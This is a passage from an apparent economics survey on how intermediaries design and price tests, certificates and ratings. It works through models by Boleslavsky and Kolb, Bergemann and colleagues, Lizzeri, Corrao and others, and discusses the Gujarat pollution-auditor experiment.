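| Prior 3/10, types 0 to 3/2 | 0.099 | 0.108 | 0.118 |
| Prior 3/10, types 0 to 2 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.123 |

The coercive test helps the regulator in both examples at the low prior because it moves the buyers of B to R*, and B is a blurred version of R*. The firm turns R* into B by replacing 45 percent of its solar recommendations and a third of its nuclear ones with "delay". No regulator could prefer B to R*, whatever its payoffs. Boleslavsky and Kolb's claim is sound here, under the conditions they state, though the improvement comes at the clients' expense.

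The paper's claim about access fees is less secure. It argues that an intermediary who sells only access leaves the regulator worse off because the fee drives some clients away. In the running example, the best fee drives nobody away, so the regulator gets what it would get if clients ran their own tests. At a prior of 3/10, that is still less than it gets from the menu. But with types from 0 to 2, every client pays the best fee of 0.35, and the regulator does better with the fee (0.109) than with the menu (0.100). Under the fee, the clients who want nuclear most run R*, which the menu would not let them do.

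### Disclosure, mergers and competition

Boleslavsky and Kolb suggest, based on Proposition 4, that three policy changes could each leave the decision maker worse off. These are rules exposing clients' motives, mergers between clients and research firms, and competition among research firms. Each would let every client have its favourite test, so the same comparison applies to all three. At a prior of 1/2, the regulator would do worse, going from 0.185 to 0.079. If the firm had been running the least informative neutral test, the regulator would instead do better, going from 0.060 to 0.079.

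Some nonprofits need not name their donors. If a new law made them do so, the regulator would learn nothing useful from the names, but the research firm would learn how much each group wants solar or nuclear and would stop selling neutral tests. The usual argument for disclosure is that readers should discount research from interested parties, which matters when they can't judge the research design themselves. The model assumes that they can, so it finds a harm from disclosure but leaves out the main benefit.

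The lesson about competition applies to rival sellers who serve one client, not to rival clients who each send evidence to the same regulator, which is the case people often have in mind when they defend open lobbying. Suppose that at a prior of 1/2 a solar group runs L* and a nuclear group runs R*, and that the errors in the two studies are unrelated. Together the studies prove the state 58 percent of the time. Otherwise they leave the regulator at a belief of 0.4, and it delays. Its average payoff is 0.174, more than twice what it gets when only one client runs a test, and close to the best it can get from the monopolist's menu. This figure is only a rough guide, because the two groups would probably not stick to L* and R* once each knew about the other. Still, it shows that a regulator's best protection against one-sided research may be a second client rather than a monopolist.

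### Whether the regulator can trust the result

Boleslavsky and Kolb open their paper with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's 1954 promise to use "every scientific means" to get all the facts. In their model, the firm keeps such promises, but a fee that depended on the result would tempt it to break them.

L* and R* work only if the regulator fully trusts the firm's reports. R* moves the regulator's belief to exactly 2/3, the lowest at which it backs nuclear. If the regulator suspects that the firm misreports one unfavourable result in ten, its belief after a recommendation of nuclear is only 0.645, and it delays. With a neutral test that reveals the state, the regulator would still follow a recommendation of nuclear if it thought that the firm misreported up to half of the unfavourable results. A firm that regulators don't fully trust therefore has another reason to make its neutral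 test informative.

A flat fee removes the direct reward for a false result, but the firm may still hope that the client will come back. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much this can matter. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

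Independent engineers repeated the auditors' readings soon afterward. Among factories under the ordinary rules, auditors reported 93 percent within the limit for airborne particles and 73 percent at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The engineers found 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

The reports had lost most of their value, as the model would predict when nobody trusts the intermediary. The regulator thought them useless for enforcement and reviewed them as a formality. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost an estimated 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

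Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new auditing system. Under it, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the more accurate half.

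Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported fewer legal readings under the new one, so the result didn't come from better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14 percent.

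The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this part mattered on its own. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The 2015 rules also require a second check of the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

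The parts of the Gujarat reform would affect the research firm's market differently. Surprise rechecks would leave a client free to buy whichever test it liked and would make it harder for the firm to falsify the result, which supports the commitment not to do so that Boleslavsky and Kolb assume. Random assignment and central payment would end the market, since the client would no longer choose the test or pay for it. An auditor measures something the law has already defined, so the state can take over the hiring without much loss. But somebody has to decide what a study of reactor costs will investigate and how, and if the state pays for the study, it has to make that choice itself.

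## When the decision maker is the buyer

A regulator that wants to choose what a study investigates can pay for the study. The intermediary then sells to the person who will act on the results, and it knows the buyer's tastes but not the buyer's beliefs. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018) solved this problem in *The Design and Price of Information*. Much of the trade in information takes this form, as when lenders buy credit records and advertisers buy consumer profiles. Li, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally*, cite a count of 1,400 data brokers in the United States.

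Suppose an energy company will build one power plant. A nuclear plant earns it 1 if reactors come in near budget (state 1) and nothing otherwise (state 0). A solar plant earns it 1 in state 0 and nothing in state 1. The company's own research gives it a private belief x that the state is 1. The intermediary knows how such beliefs vary among companies, but not what this company believes. It posts a menu of tests, each at a fixed price. The company buys at most one test, sees the result and builds. The intermediary doesn't care which plant the company chooses.

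### What a test is worth to the company

Without a test, the company builds nuclear if x is at least 1/2 and solar otherwise, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Suppose a test leads it to the right plant with probability π₁ in state 1 and π₀ in state 0. The test is then worth

xπ₁ + (1 − x)π₀ − max(x, 1 − x),

or zero if this is negative, because the company can ignore the result.

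The earlier study returned "promising" with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0, so π₁ is 0.9 and π₀ is 0.7. The study is worth 0.30 to a company with a belief of 0.5 and 0.14 to one with a belief of 0.7. A company with a belief of 0.2 would pay nothing for it, because even "promising" would raise its belief only to 0.43, and it would still build solar.

Full disclosure of the state is worth the smaller of x and 1 − x, the chance that the company would otherwise build the wrong plant. This value is highest, at 0.5, for a company with a belief of 1/2, and every other test is also worth most to that company. The surer a company is of solar, the less it expects news in favour of nuclear, and the less such news would move it. If the two plants earn different amounts when they are the right choice, the buyer who pays most is still the one with no preference between them, but its belief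 is no longer 1/2. For example, if nuclear can earn 3 and solar 1, that buyer has a belief of 1/4.

In the balanced case of the interested-client model, the client with no preference pays least, because either decision suits it equally well. The company, by contrast, has no preference because it doesn't know which plant is right, so it gains the most from finding out.

### Why the menu always includes full disclosure

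The best menu includes full disclosure. If a menu left it out, the intermediary could replace the most expensive test with full disclosure at the same price. Every company that bought the old test would be better off, because full disclosure never leads to the wrong plant, and any company that switched from a cheaper test would pay more than before. The intermediary could then raise the price by the smallest gain among the old test's buyers without losing any of them. It would earn more than it did from the original menu.

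This argument works only if every buyer agrees that full disclosure is the best test. Clients with a stake in the decision don't agree, since a client that wants solar, for example, prefers L*, which hides some of the evidence for nuclear. Boleslavsky and Kolb note that full disclosure is generically not on their menu. In the running example, the exception is the neutral test at a prior of 1/2.

The menu may also include a weaker test, and Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin show that such a test makes errors in at most one state. The earlier study makes errors in both. Suppose the intermediary improves it by raising π₁ from 0.9 to 1 and π₀ from 0.7 to 0.8. A company that follows the results gains 0.1x + 0.1(1 − x), which is 0.1 whatever it believes. A company that would ignore some of the results gains at most 0.1. The intermediary can therefore raise the price by 0.1 without losing a buyer or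 tempting anyone to switch to this test.

So an intermediary that wants to sell a worse product should leave out information rather than scramble it. The credit agency Equifax sells lenders a service that monitors borrowers for new debts between loan approval and closing, and the cheaper versions track fewer kinds of warning sign. If a single warning sign is enough to refuse a loan, a lender with a cheaper version will sometimes lend to a bad borrower but never turn away a good one.

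The argument depends on buyers having the same stakes. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) studies buyers who share a known belief but face different decisions, which the intermediary can't see. An extra 0.1 of accuracy is worth more to some of these buyers than to others. In a symmetric setting, the paper finds that offering only full disclosure is best if the decisions of higher types depend less on the state. If they depend more on it, the best menu is a range of tests that each reveal the truth with some probability and otherwise return noise. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin rule out this kind of product.

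### Two companies and two prices

Now suppose there are two kinds of company, with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.7. Without a test, the first builds solar and the second builds nuclear. Full disclosure is worth 0.20 to the first and 0.30 to the second. If the intermediary sells only full disclosure, it can charge 0.20 and sell to both, or charge 0.30 and sell only to the second.

It can do better by adding a test that is always right in state 0 but returns "promising" only some of the time in state 1. If the probability of "promising" in state 1 is 4/7, the test is worthless to the nuclear company, which would build its plant after either result. "Promising" supports the choice it was already going to make, and "unpromising" lowers its belief only to 1/2, too little to change its decision. The solar company would pay 0.2 × 4/7, or about 0.11, because "promising" proves that it should switch to nuclear.

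The intermediary can raise the probability further, since the nuclear company gets nothing from this test and pays its full value for the other one. At a probability of π₁, the test is worth 0.2π₁ to the solar company and 0.7π₁ − 0.4 to the nuclear company. These values are equal when π₁ is 0.8.

| | Price | Worth to the solar company | Worth to the nuclear company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
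| Weaker test (π₁ = 0.8, π₀ = 1) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The solar company buys the weaker test, the nuclear company buys full disclosure, and neither keeps any surplus. The weaker test serves the same purpose as the neutral test because both companies value it equally.

If the two kinds are equally common, this menu earns 0.23 per company, against 0.20 from full disclosure alone. In that case, the nuclear company loses the 0.10 it would have kept at a price of 0.20, and the solar company builds the wrong plant 4 percent of the time. The menu's advantage over full disclosure is greatest, at 27 percent, when two thirds of companies are nuclear. When fewer than two sevenths are, the intermediary earns more by selling full disclosure to everybody at 0.20.

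The intermediary gains nothing by offering a weaker test if both types of company would build the same plant without more information. Suppose their beliefs are 0.7 and 0.9. A test that is always right in state 1 and right half the time in state 0 is worth half as much as full disclosure to both types, so offering it doesn't separate the keen buyers from the others. The same is true when all clients want nuclear. The intermediary sells full disclosure at 0.10 to both types if at most a third of companies have the belief 0.7. If more do, it sells full disclosure at 0.30 to those companies only.

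A company that buys a test meant for another can also use the results differently from the intended buyer. The nuclear company would ignore "unpromising" from the test with π₁ of 4/7, while the solar company would act on both results. An interested client can't do this, because the regulator responds the same way whoever paid. With three or more actions and three or more kinds of buyer, the intermediary has to deter buyers from both misstating their belief and disregarding the recommendation, which makes the best menu much harder to find. *Selling Training Data* (2026) studies buyers whose hidden information is a data set. These buyers can pretend to have worse data by blurring their own, so the seller must leave buyers with better data at least as well off as buyers with worse data.

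Buyers might also buy several cheap tests and combine them. Here, two runs of the weaker test would cost 0.32, more than full disclosure, so no buyer would do this. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) proves that for any menu, the seller can earn the same revenue from a menu that gives buyers no reason to combine purchases.

The fixed fee matters more here than with interested clients, who agree with the intermediary on how likely each result is, because the two companies disagree about how likely each state is. Suppose the intermediary sells only full disclosure and charges 0.36 if the state is 1 and 0.16 if it is 0. The solar company expects to pay 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20, and the nuclear company expects to pay 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30. The intermediary collects the full value from both, and both get the best test. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin rule out such fees, and expect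 that an intermediary who sold tests in sequence could earn more by tying payments to the state in a similar way.

### Many beliefs and many actions

When beliefs can take any value, the best menu still has at most two tests, and often just one. If beliefs are evenly spread from 0 to 1, the intermediary sells full disclosure at 0.25 to companies with beliefs between 1/4 and 3/4, earning an average of 0.125 per company. One test is enough if the virtual types rise steadily with the belief, or if the best price for solar-leaning companies is also the best price for nuclear-leaning ones.

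Selling a second test can raise revenue when buyers' beliefs cluster around different values. In an example from the paper, many companies have beliefs near 0.2 and many others have beliefs near 0.7. The intermediary sells full disclosure at a high price to the companies near 0.7, and sells those near 0.2 a weaker test that is correct about 79 percent of the time in state 1. At these prices, companies with beliefs up to about 0.55 prefer the weaker test, including the company at 1/2, which values full disclosure more than any other buyer does. To sell full disclosure to that company, the intermediary would have to make the weaker test worse and cheaper, and would lose revenue from the more numerous companies near 0.2. In the interested-client model, by contrast, the intermediary needs two or three tests even when types are evenly spread.

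An intermediary that wants a simple menu may sell only full disclosure. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2022) examines how much revenue this can lose. Suppose the best menu has k tests. At least one of them brings in 1/k or more of the revenue. If the intermediary sells only full disclosure, at that test's price, everyone who bought the test will buy full disclosure, since it is worth at least as much to them. The best menu therefore earns at most k times as much as full disclosure alone. With two states and two actions, the best menu has at most two tests, so it earns at most twice as much as full disclosure alone.

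The gap between the best menu and full disclosure alone can be larger with more actions, because each extra action adds a belief at which the buyer changes its choice, and so another way for a test to suit some buyers better than others. For n actions, Bergemann, Cai and colleagues show that the best menu earns at most 3n − 1 times as much as full disclosure alone. They also construct cases in which the gap grows in proportion to n. In these cases, the value of full disclosure varies so widely across buyers that any single price earns the same small amount, while a menu with a different test for each range of beliefs earns a fixed share of the total value. The number of tests in the best menu also grows at least in proportion to n.

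With three states, the gap between the revenue from the best menu and the revenue from selling only full disclosure has no limit, even if the buyer has only three actions and earns 1 for matching the action to the state. With N kinds of buyer, the gap can grow at least as fast as the seventh root of N. But if beliefs in this three-state setting are evenly spread, selling only full disclosure, at a price of 1/3, is optimal.

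These are worst cases, and the populations behind them are contrived. A seller of real data may find it hard to compute the best menu, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of things the data describes. Li and colleagues avoid listing all the states by sampling them. When they tested this method on selling traffic data to drivers choosing routes, 40 samples were enough to get 95 percent of the best possible revenue.

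### When somebody reacts to what the buyer learns

A seller of goods might raise its price if it knows that the buyer will get expert advice, whereas the company's research didn't affect the state of the world. Evans and Park (2026), in *Selling Information for Bilateral Trade*, study a buyer considering a good when neither the buyer nor the seller knows its value to the buyer. Suppose the good is a machine that costs c to make and is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The intermediary, who can measure this value, posts a test and a fee. The seller then names a price, and the buyer decides whether to buy the test and whether to buy the machine. The buyer pays for the advice partly because it might not trust an adviser paid by the seller. Since 2012, Britain has barred independent financial advisers from taking commissions on certain investment products.

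Without an intermediary, the seller charges 1/2, the average value, and the buyer always buys if c is below 1/2. Suppose c = 0 and the intermediary offers a test that fully reveals the machine's value. A buyer who takes the test buys the machine only if it is worth more than the price. The seller's best price is still 1/2, but it now sells half the time and earns 0.25. The seller could instead cut its price until the buyer took the machine without a test. This limits the intermediary's fee to 0.031, because with a higher fee the buyer would accept the machine untested at a price above 0.25, and the seller would earn more by charging that price. The buyer's expected gain after the fee is 0.094.

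The best single test reveals only whether the machine is worth more than 0.297 to the buyer, and the intermediary sells it for 0.07. The buyer then buys the machine 70 percent of the time at any price within a range, so the seller raises its price to 0.55, which leaves the buyer with no gain after the fee. The seller earns 0.386, the same as it would earn by cutting its price to 0.386 and selling without a test. The intermediary earns more than it would from full disclosure because the seller is more willing to let the buyer pay for this test.

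If the intermediary can sell a menu of tests, it offers every threshold from 0 to about 0.37, and the buyer chooses among them after hearing the price. The tests with low thresholds are for buyers who hear a low price, and the intermediary never sells one in equilibrium. Offering them makes the buyer less likely to skip the test at a low price, so the seller gains less by cutting its price, and the fee rises to 0.089.

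In both versions, the buyer ends up with nothing and the seller earns less than it would without the intermediary if c is below the average value. The effect on total welfare depends on c. Without advice, the buyer takes every machine, which wastes little if machines are cheap to make and a great deal if they are expensive. With the threshold test, the buyer turns down some machines that are worth more than they cost. The table gives the total gain from trade, including fees, when values are evenly spread and the intermediary offers one test:

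| Cost of the machine | No intermediary | Monopolist with one test | Competing intermediaries | Buyer's share under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.240 | 0.080 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.179 | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.020 |

The monopolist lowers total welfare when c is below about 0.18 and raises it when c is higher. If c is 0.6, which is more than the average machine is worth, no trade happens without the monopolist. The monopolist makes trade fully efficient and takes the whole gain.

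Competing intermediaries would provide full disclosure for free, and the seller would charge the monopoly price. Total welfare is then lower than with a monopolist in every row, but the buyer is better off, so Evans and Park's result gives a regulator who cares mainly about buyers no reason to protect the monopolist. Boleslavsky and Kolb, by contrast, argued against competition because the decision maker itself could lose from it. Evans and Park's result also requires the intermediary to move before the seller. If the seller commits publicly to a price first, it charges the monopoly price, and total welfare is the same as under competition.

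The table below sets both kinds of buyer against the interested client, in the running example where that matters.

| | Interested client (Boleslavsky and Kolb) | Decision maker with a private belief (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin) | Decision maker facing a price-setting seller (Evans and Park) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys | A party that wants a particular decision | The person who decides | The person who decides whether to buy a good |
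| What is hidden | How much the client wants each decision | What the buyer already believes | Nothing at first, and later perhaps the price the seller quotes |
| Who would pay most | Prior 1/2: the keenest supporters of nuclear. Prior 3/10: those who want only solar | The buyer with no preference between its actions | All buyers start out alike. With a menu, the one who hears the highest price at which it still buys a test |
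| Is full disclosure on the menu? | Only at a prior of exactly 1/2, as one version of the neutral test | Always | No, only tests with a threshold |
| Who gets a distorted test | Prior 1/2: clients in the middle. Prior 3/10: mild supporters of solar and the keenest supporters of nuclear | Sometimes, buyers who would pay less for full disclosure | Every buyer |

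## When the client already knows the facts

If a reactor builder knows its own costs and declines to let an outside firm check them, a regulator has reason to suspect that they are very high. Boleslavsky and Kolb's clients don't face this suspicion because they know only their own preferences. Nor does anybody learn anything when an energy company declines to buy a study for its own use. When clients know the facts, an intermediary can charge them for avoiding suspicion, and may earn a great deal while revealing little.

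Most work on this problem concerns certifiers and rating agencies. The client usually owns an asset, such as a bond, and the decision maker is a market of competing buyers, so the asset sells for what buyers expect it to be worth.

### The blank certificate

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies an intermediary that can find out exactly what the client knows. The intermediary commits to a fee and to a rule for what it will publish. The client then decides whether to pay, and buyers can see whether the client paid. Lizzeri finds that a monopoly intermediary publishes only whether the asset meets a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the surplus.

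Suppose asset values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without an intermediary, every asset sells for 0.50, because every owner would claim to have a good one. If the intermediary published an asset's exact value for a fee, its most profitable fee would be 0.25. Owners of assets worth more than 0.50 would pay it, and the rest would sell untested for 0.25, the average value of the untested assets. The intermediary would earn an average of 0.125 per owner, counting those who don't pay.

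Now suppose the intermediary charges 0.45 for a blank certificate, which records only that the client paid. If buyers expect the owners of assets above 0.60 to pay, a certified asset sells for 0.80 and an uncertified one for 0.30. The gap of 0.50 is more than the fee, so owners of assets worth 0.59 or even 0.10 also want a certificate. Buyers would then have to expect a lower cutoff, but the gap is 0.50 at every cutoff, so the cutoff keeps falling until everybody pays. Certified assets then sell for 0.50, and buyers assume that an owner who still refuses has an asset worth nothing. The intermediary can raise its fee to just under 0.50 and take almost the whole surplus.

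The profit comes from the owners of poor assets, who pay nearly 0.50 because the certificate lets them pass for average. These owners would pay less if the intermediary published anything precise. In the energy market, the intermediary had to announce a coercive test to make refusal unattractive. Here the buyers' suspicion does this, and the intermediary never has to carry out a threat.

The result depends on buyers believing that anyone who refuses certification has a worthless asset, which may look contrived when nobody refuses. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, point out that the owner of the worthless asset can be the one who refuses. Buyers then see an uncertified asset and correctly believe it is worthless.

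A second weakness is that if buyers expect nobody to pay and ignore certificates, nobody will pay. Revealing a little information helps. Suppose the intermediary publishes the true value one time in ten. Owners of good assets then gain most from paying, so buyers have a reason to think well of a client who does, and the intermediary can still charge nearly 0.45. Ali and colleagues therefore describe Lizzeri's solution as a nearly uninformative test with a high fee.

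The minimal standard matters when some assets should not change hands. If values run from −0.20 to 0.80, a blank certificate brings in 0.30 per client. If the intermediary certifies only assets worth more than 0, it can charge four fifths of clients 0.40 each and earn 0.32 on average across all clients, because no buyer ends up with an asset worth less than 0.

### Why an intermediary might reveal more

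Lizzeri's intermediary has to withhold information even when it could profit from disclosing it. The owner of an asset worth 0.90 sells it for 0.50 with a blank certificate, and would pay up to 0.40 more to have the value announced. *The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2007) assumes that the two sides can renegotiate at this point. The intermediary then publishes every rating that is better than what buyers assume about unpublished ones, so it cannot maintain its policy of silence.

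Disclosing nothing also causes no loss of efficiency in Lizzeri's market. Publishing values would raise some prices and lower others, but the same assets would change hands. Information is useful in Celik and Strausz's model because the buyer chooses how much to buy, and better information leads to a better quantity. The seller knows only the probability θ that its product is of high quality. In their example, θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a seller earns θ² if the buyer believes the probability is θ.

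One blank certificate at one price earns the intermediary 0.25 per client. It can earn more by selling the same blank certificate at every price from 0 to 1 and letting the buyer see which price the seller paid. If the buyer believes that a seller who pays θ² has probability θ, every seller gets back what it paid, whichever price it picks. Sellers therefore have no reason to misrepresent themselves. The buyer learns everything the sellers know, and the intermediary earns 0.333 on average without testing anything. Sellers who are indifferent might not be honest, but Celik and Strausz show that the intermediary can use slightly different menus to give sellers a strict reason to be honest and still earn almost as much.

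A test that revealed the quality of every product would create a surplus of 0.50, but the intermediary could not collect much of it. Sellers with a low θ expect to fail, so a flat fee deters them. The most profitable flat fee, about 0.41, brings in only 0.22. Celik and Strausz prove for their general model that the most profitable menu reveals everything sellers know but not everything that tests could discover.

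### Ratings that rest on the client's word

Rating agencies often can't check what their clients tell them, as Moody's acknowledges in its code of conduct. Corrao (2023), in *Mediation Markets*, studies an intermediary that has no information of its own and doesn't verify what the client says. The client reports the state. Based on the report, the intermediary sends the market a message, which may be noisy, and charges the client a fee. As in Lizzeri's model, the market believes the worst of a client who refuses to take part. Moody's publishes the names of issuers who decline to take part, so the market can see refusals in practice too.

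Corrao's main example is a bank holding an asset whose value θ only the bank knows. Each trader bets against the bank if the market's estimate x of the asset's value falls below that trader's threshold. The bank survives with probability G(x), the share of traders who don't bet against it. If it survives, the asset is worth (1 − δ)x + δθ to it, a mixture of the market's estimate and the true value. The bank can't credibly tell the market anything on its own, because it would always claim the highest value.

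Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal odds, thresholds are uniformly distributed, and δ = 1/2. A rating of 1 is worth 1 to a bank with a good asset and 0.50 to a bank with a worthless one. A rating of 0 is worth nothing to either. If the agency charges a price above 0.50 and up to 1 for the top rating, only the good bank buys it. The agency therefore charges 1 and keeps the good bank's entire gain.

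The same reasoning works for any test. Good banks get favourable results more often than bad banks, and they value a favourable opinion more because they have more to lose by failing. Some difference in fees is therefore small enough for a good bank to accept but large enough to deter a bad bank from posing as a good one. So Corrao's intermediary can produce every distribution of posteriors that it could if it saw the facts. With many possible values, it can still produce any feasible distribution of market estimates, although it may have to pick the grading rule at random after the client has reported.

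In the two-value case, the agency reveals everything, as it would under a contract written for the bank. Disclosure differs between the two arrangements if the asset's value can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose values are evenly spread, δ is still 1/2, and G(x) = 2x − x², which means few traders are easily alarmed.

Before learning its value, the bank would choose to have values below 1/2 published exactly and all higher values given the same top grade. When the market's opinion is already high, raising it further barely improves the bank's odds of survival, so the bank would rather share the top grade than risk a middling one. The monopolist instead publishes all values up to 2/3 and gives the top grade only to those above. A bank with a value of 0.50 pays 0.27 to have it published. Banks above 2/3 pay 0.56 for the top grade, which the market takes to mean an average value of 5/6.

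| Contract | Values published exactly | Total gain | Agency gets | Bank gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the bank | Below 1/2 | 0.419 | 0 | 0.419 |
| Agency can verify values | Below 1/2 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0 |
| Agency relies on reports | Below 2/3 | 0.418 | 0.292 | 0.126 |

Like Mussa and Rosen's monopolist, the agency wants to make the lower items on its menu less attractive so that better clients will pay more. Its product is the market's good opinion, so it lowers the market's opinion of a bank worth 0.60 by taking that bank out of the top grade and publishing its value. Market estimates must average to the prior, so the market's opinion of the banks still in the top grade rises, and traders learn more. An agency that could verify values would have no rents to limit and would publish only what suits the bank.

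As δ, the bank's stake in the true value, rises from 0 to 1, the agency's cutoff moves from 1/2 to 3/4. But the agency earns only 0.002 more at a cutoff of 2/3 than at 1/2. Corrao's general condition is that the rents be concave in the market's estimate, which holds for many but not all distributions of traders.

### When the client can hide the result

In the markets above, buyers could see whether a client had gone to the intermediary. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues report that when Standard & Poor's began rating corporate governance in 2003, it promised not to disclose which companies had approached it, and said that most rated companies kept their ratings to themselves. They find that clients hide ratings only if buyers can't see who has hired the intermediary and the clients were unsure of their own quality beforehand.

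In Ali and colleagues' model, owners know nothing about their assets at first. If buyers could see an owner refuse the intermediary's service, they would pay that owner the average price, and the intermediary would have nothing to sell. The intermediary's power comes from buyers' doubt about what a missing score means.

Suppose an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the intermediary offers a free, fully revealing test and charges 1 for publishing the score. In one equilibrium, owners with a score of 1 publish it, buyers infer that an asset without a published score is worth 0, and the intermediary earns 0.50, the whole surplus. In another, buyers expect nobody to publish, so an asset without a published score sells for 0.50. No owner would then pay 1 to publish and sell for 1, and the intermediary earns nothing. Ali and colleagues prove that any scheme that can earn nearly the whole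 surplus in one equilibrium earns nearly nothing in another.

They therefore look for the scheme with the best guaranteed revenue. With the fully revealing test, the intermediary can charge just under 0.50. An owner with a score of 1 then keeps more than 0.50 by publishing. Owners who don't publish never sell for more than 0.50, so those with a score of 1 always publish. This guarantees the intermediary revenue of about 0.25.

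A noisier test guarantees more revenue. Suppose an asset worth 1 scores 3/4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, while a worthless asset scores 3/4 one time in nine and 0 otherwise. A score of 3/4 then means a 75 percent chance that the asset is good. An owner who publishes that score keeps about 0.25 after the fee. Even if buyers expected only owners with a score of 1 to publish, an asset without a published score would sell for 0.25, so an owner with a score of 3/4 is just willing to publish. Owners now publish five times in nine, and the guarantee rises to 0.278.

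The intermediary can't simply give the middle score more often, because assets without a published score would then sell for more, and owners with the middle score might not publish it. But it can add more scores, each just attractive enough to publish when buyers expect only higher scores to be published. The best test has a continuum of scores between 1/2 and 1, plus a failing score of 0 that about 74 percent of worthless assets receive. With this test, the guarantee is 0.316.

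Charging for the test works less well. The fee would have to be low enough for an owner to take the test even if buyers expected no one to. That owner gains 0.50 half the time, when the asset turns out to be good, and otherwise hides the result, so a testing fee alone guarantees only about 0.25. A publication fee falls on owners who already have a good result and would lose by not publishing it. Similarly, rating agencies often give an issuer a preliminary rating and collect most of their fee only if the issuer completes the process.

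The intermediary's guaranteed share of the surplus depends heavily on the prior. The formula in Ali and colleagues gives it 95 percent if one asset in ten is good, but 11 percent if nine in ten are, because an asset without a score then already sells for up to 0.90 and good news adds little to the price.

### Students who have some idea

Many clients are between these extremes. A student, for example, has only a rough idea of her own ability. *Incentive-Compatible Information Design* (Chopra and Ely, 2025), a preliminary paper, studies a firm that sells admissions tests to such students. A college admits a student if it thinks she is likely enough to have high ability. Every student values admission at 1.

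Suppose students' estimates of the probability that they are able are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the college requires a probability of at least 3/4. If the firm sold a blank certificate at a price of 1 to only the top half, whose average is exactly 3/4, it would earn 0.50 per student and leave buyers no surplus. But students in the bottom half would be just as willing to buy, so the price would not keep them out.

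A real test earns the firm more and sorts the students. Suppose the test passes every able student and 73 percent of the others. At a price of 0.833, students who think their chance of being able is above 3/8 buy it. Three quarters of those who pass are able, so the college admits them. The firm earns 0.521, and the most confident students keep up to 0.167. Like the judge in the prosecutor's case, the college gains nothing, because it is indifferent between admitting and rejecting a student who passes.

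Chopra and Ely find that the best policy often involves two tests. In this example, a menu of two earns the same 0.521. The firm sells a guaranteed pass for 1 to students with beliefs between 0.375 and 0.677, and sells stronger students a test that only the able pass for 0.677. The weaker students pay more for the easier test. This works only if the college can't see which test a student took, since it would reject anyone it knew had a guaranteed pass. For other distributions of beliefs, the two menus earn different amounts. Under one condition on the distribution, the menu with a guaranteed pass is best. Under the opposite condition, the best menu is one in which middling students pass only if they are able, and sometimes fail even then, while some stronger students pass without being able.

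The other example is an online marketplace that sells membership to shoppers, who have only a rough idea whether they will like a product. The platform can tell them more, and it also controls what the seller learns. If shoppers knew their tastes exactly, each would value the product at 0 or 1, the seller would charge 1, and membership would be worthless. The platform instead tells members just enough that the seller does as well at a low price as at a high one. That low price is about 0.417 if shoppers' beliefs are evenly spread. The platform can then charge shoppers for access to the low price, though it must leave some of the gain to those who are most sure they will like the product.

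### Whether the firm or its investors pay

In *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) study a client who can change the facts. The main owner of a firm chooses how hard to work, and the firm's value is her effort plus fundamentals that nobody controls. She may have to sell her shares before the value is known. A rating agency sees one noisy signal of effort and another of fundamentals, and combines them with fixed weights into a single rating. It sells the rating either to the firm, which has it published, or to an investor who trades on it privately.

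The investor can already work out how much effort the owner will choose, so she wants to know only about fundamentals, and a rating she pays for puts no weight on effort. An owner who pays for a rating wants it to reflect her effort, so that she has a reason to work even if she must sell early.

A rating based on effort alone would not move the price, though, because buyers expect a certain effort and would attribute any surprise in the signal to noise. The agency has to mix the two signals so that buyers can't ignore the rating. If the variance of fundamentals is three times that of the noise in each signal, the best mixture puts a weight of 2/3 on effort, and each extra unit of effort raises the expected price by 0.75. When fundamentals are more uncertain, the agency can raise this to 1, so an owner who expects to sell next year works as hard as one who will never sell. Chaigneau and Sahuguet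 suggest that this helps explain how venture capital funds with horizons of seven to ten years can back projects that take longer to pay off.

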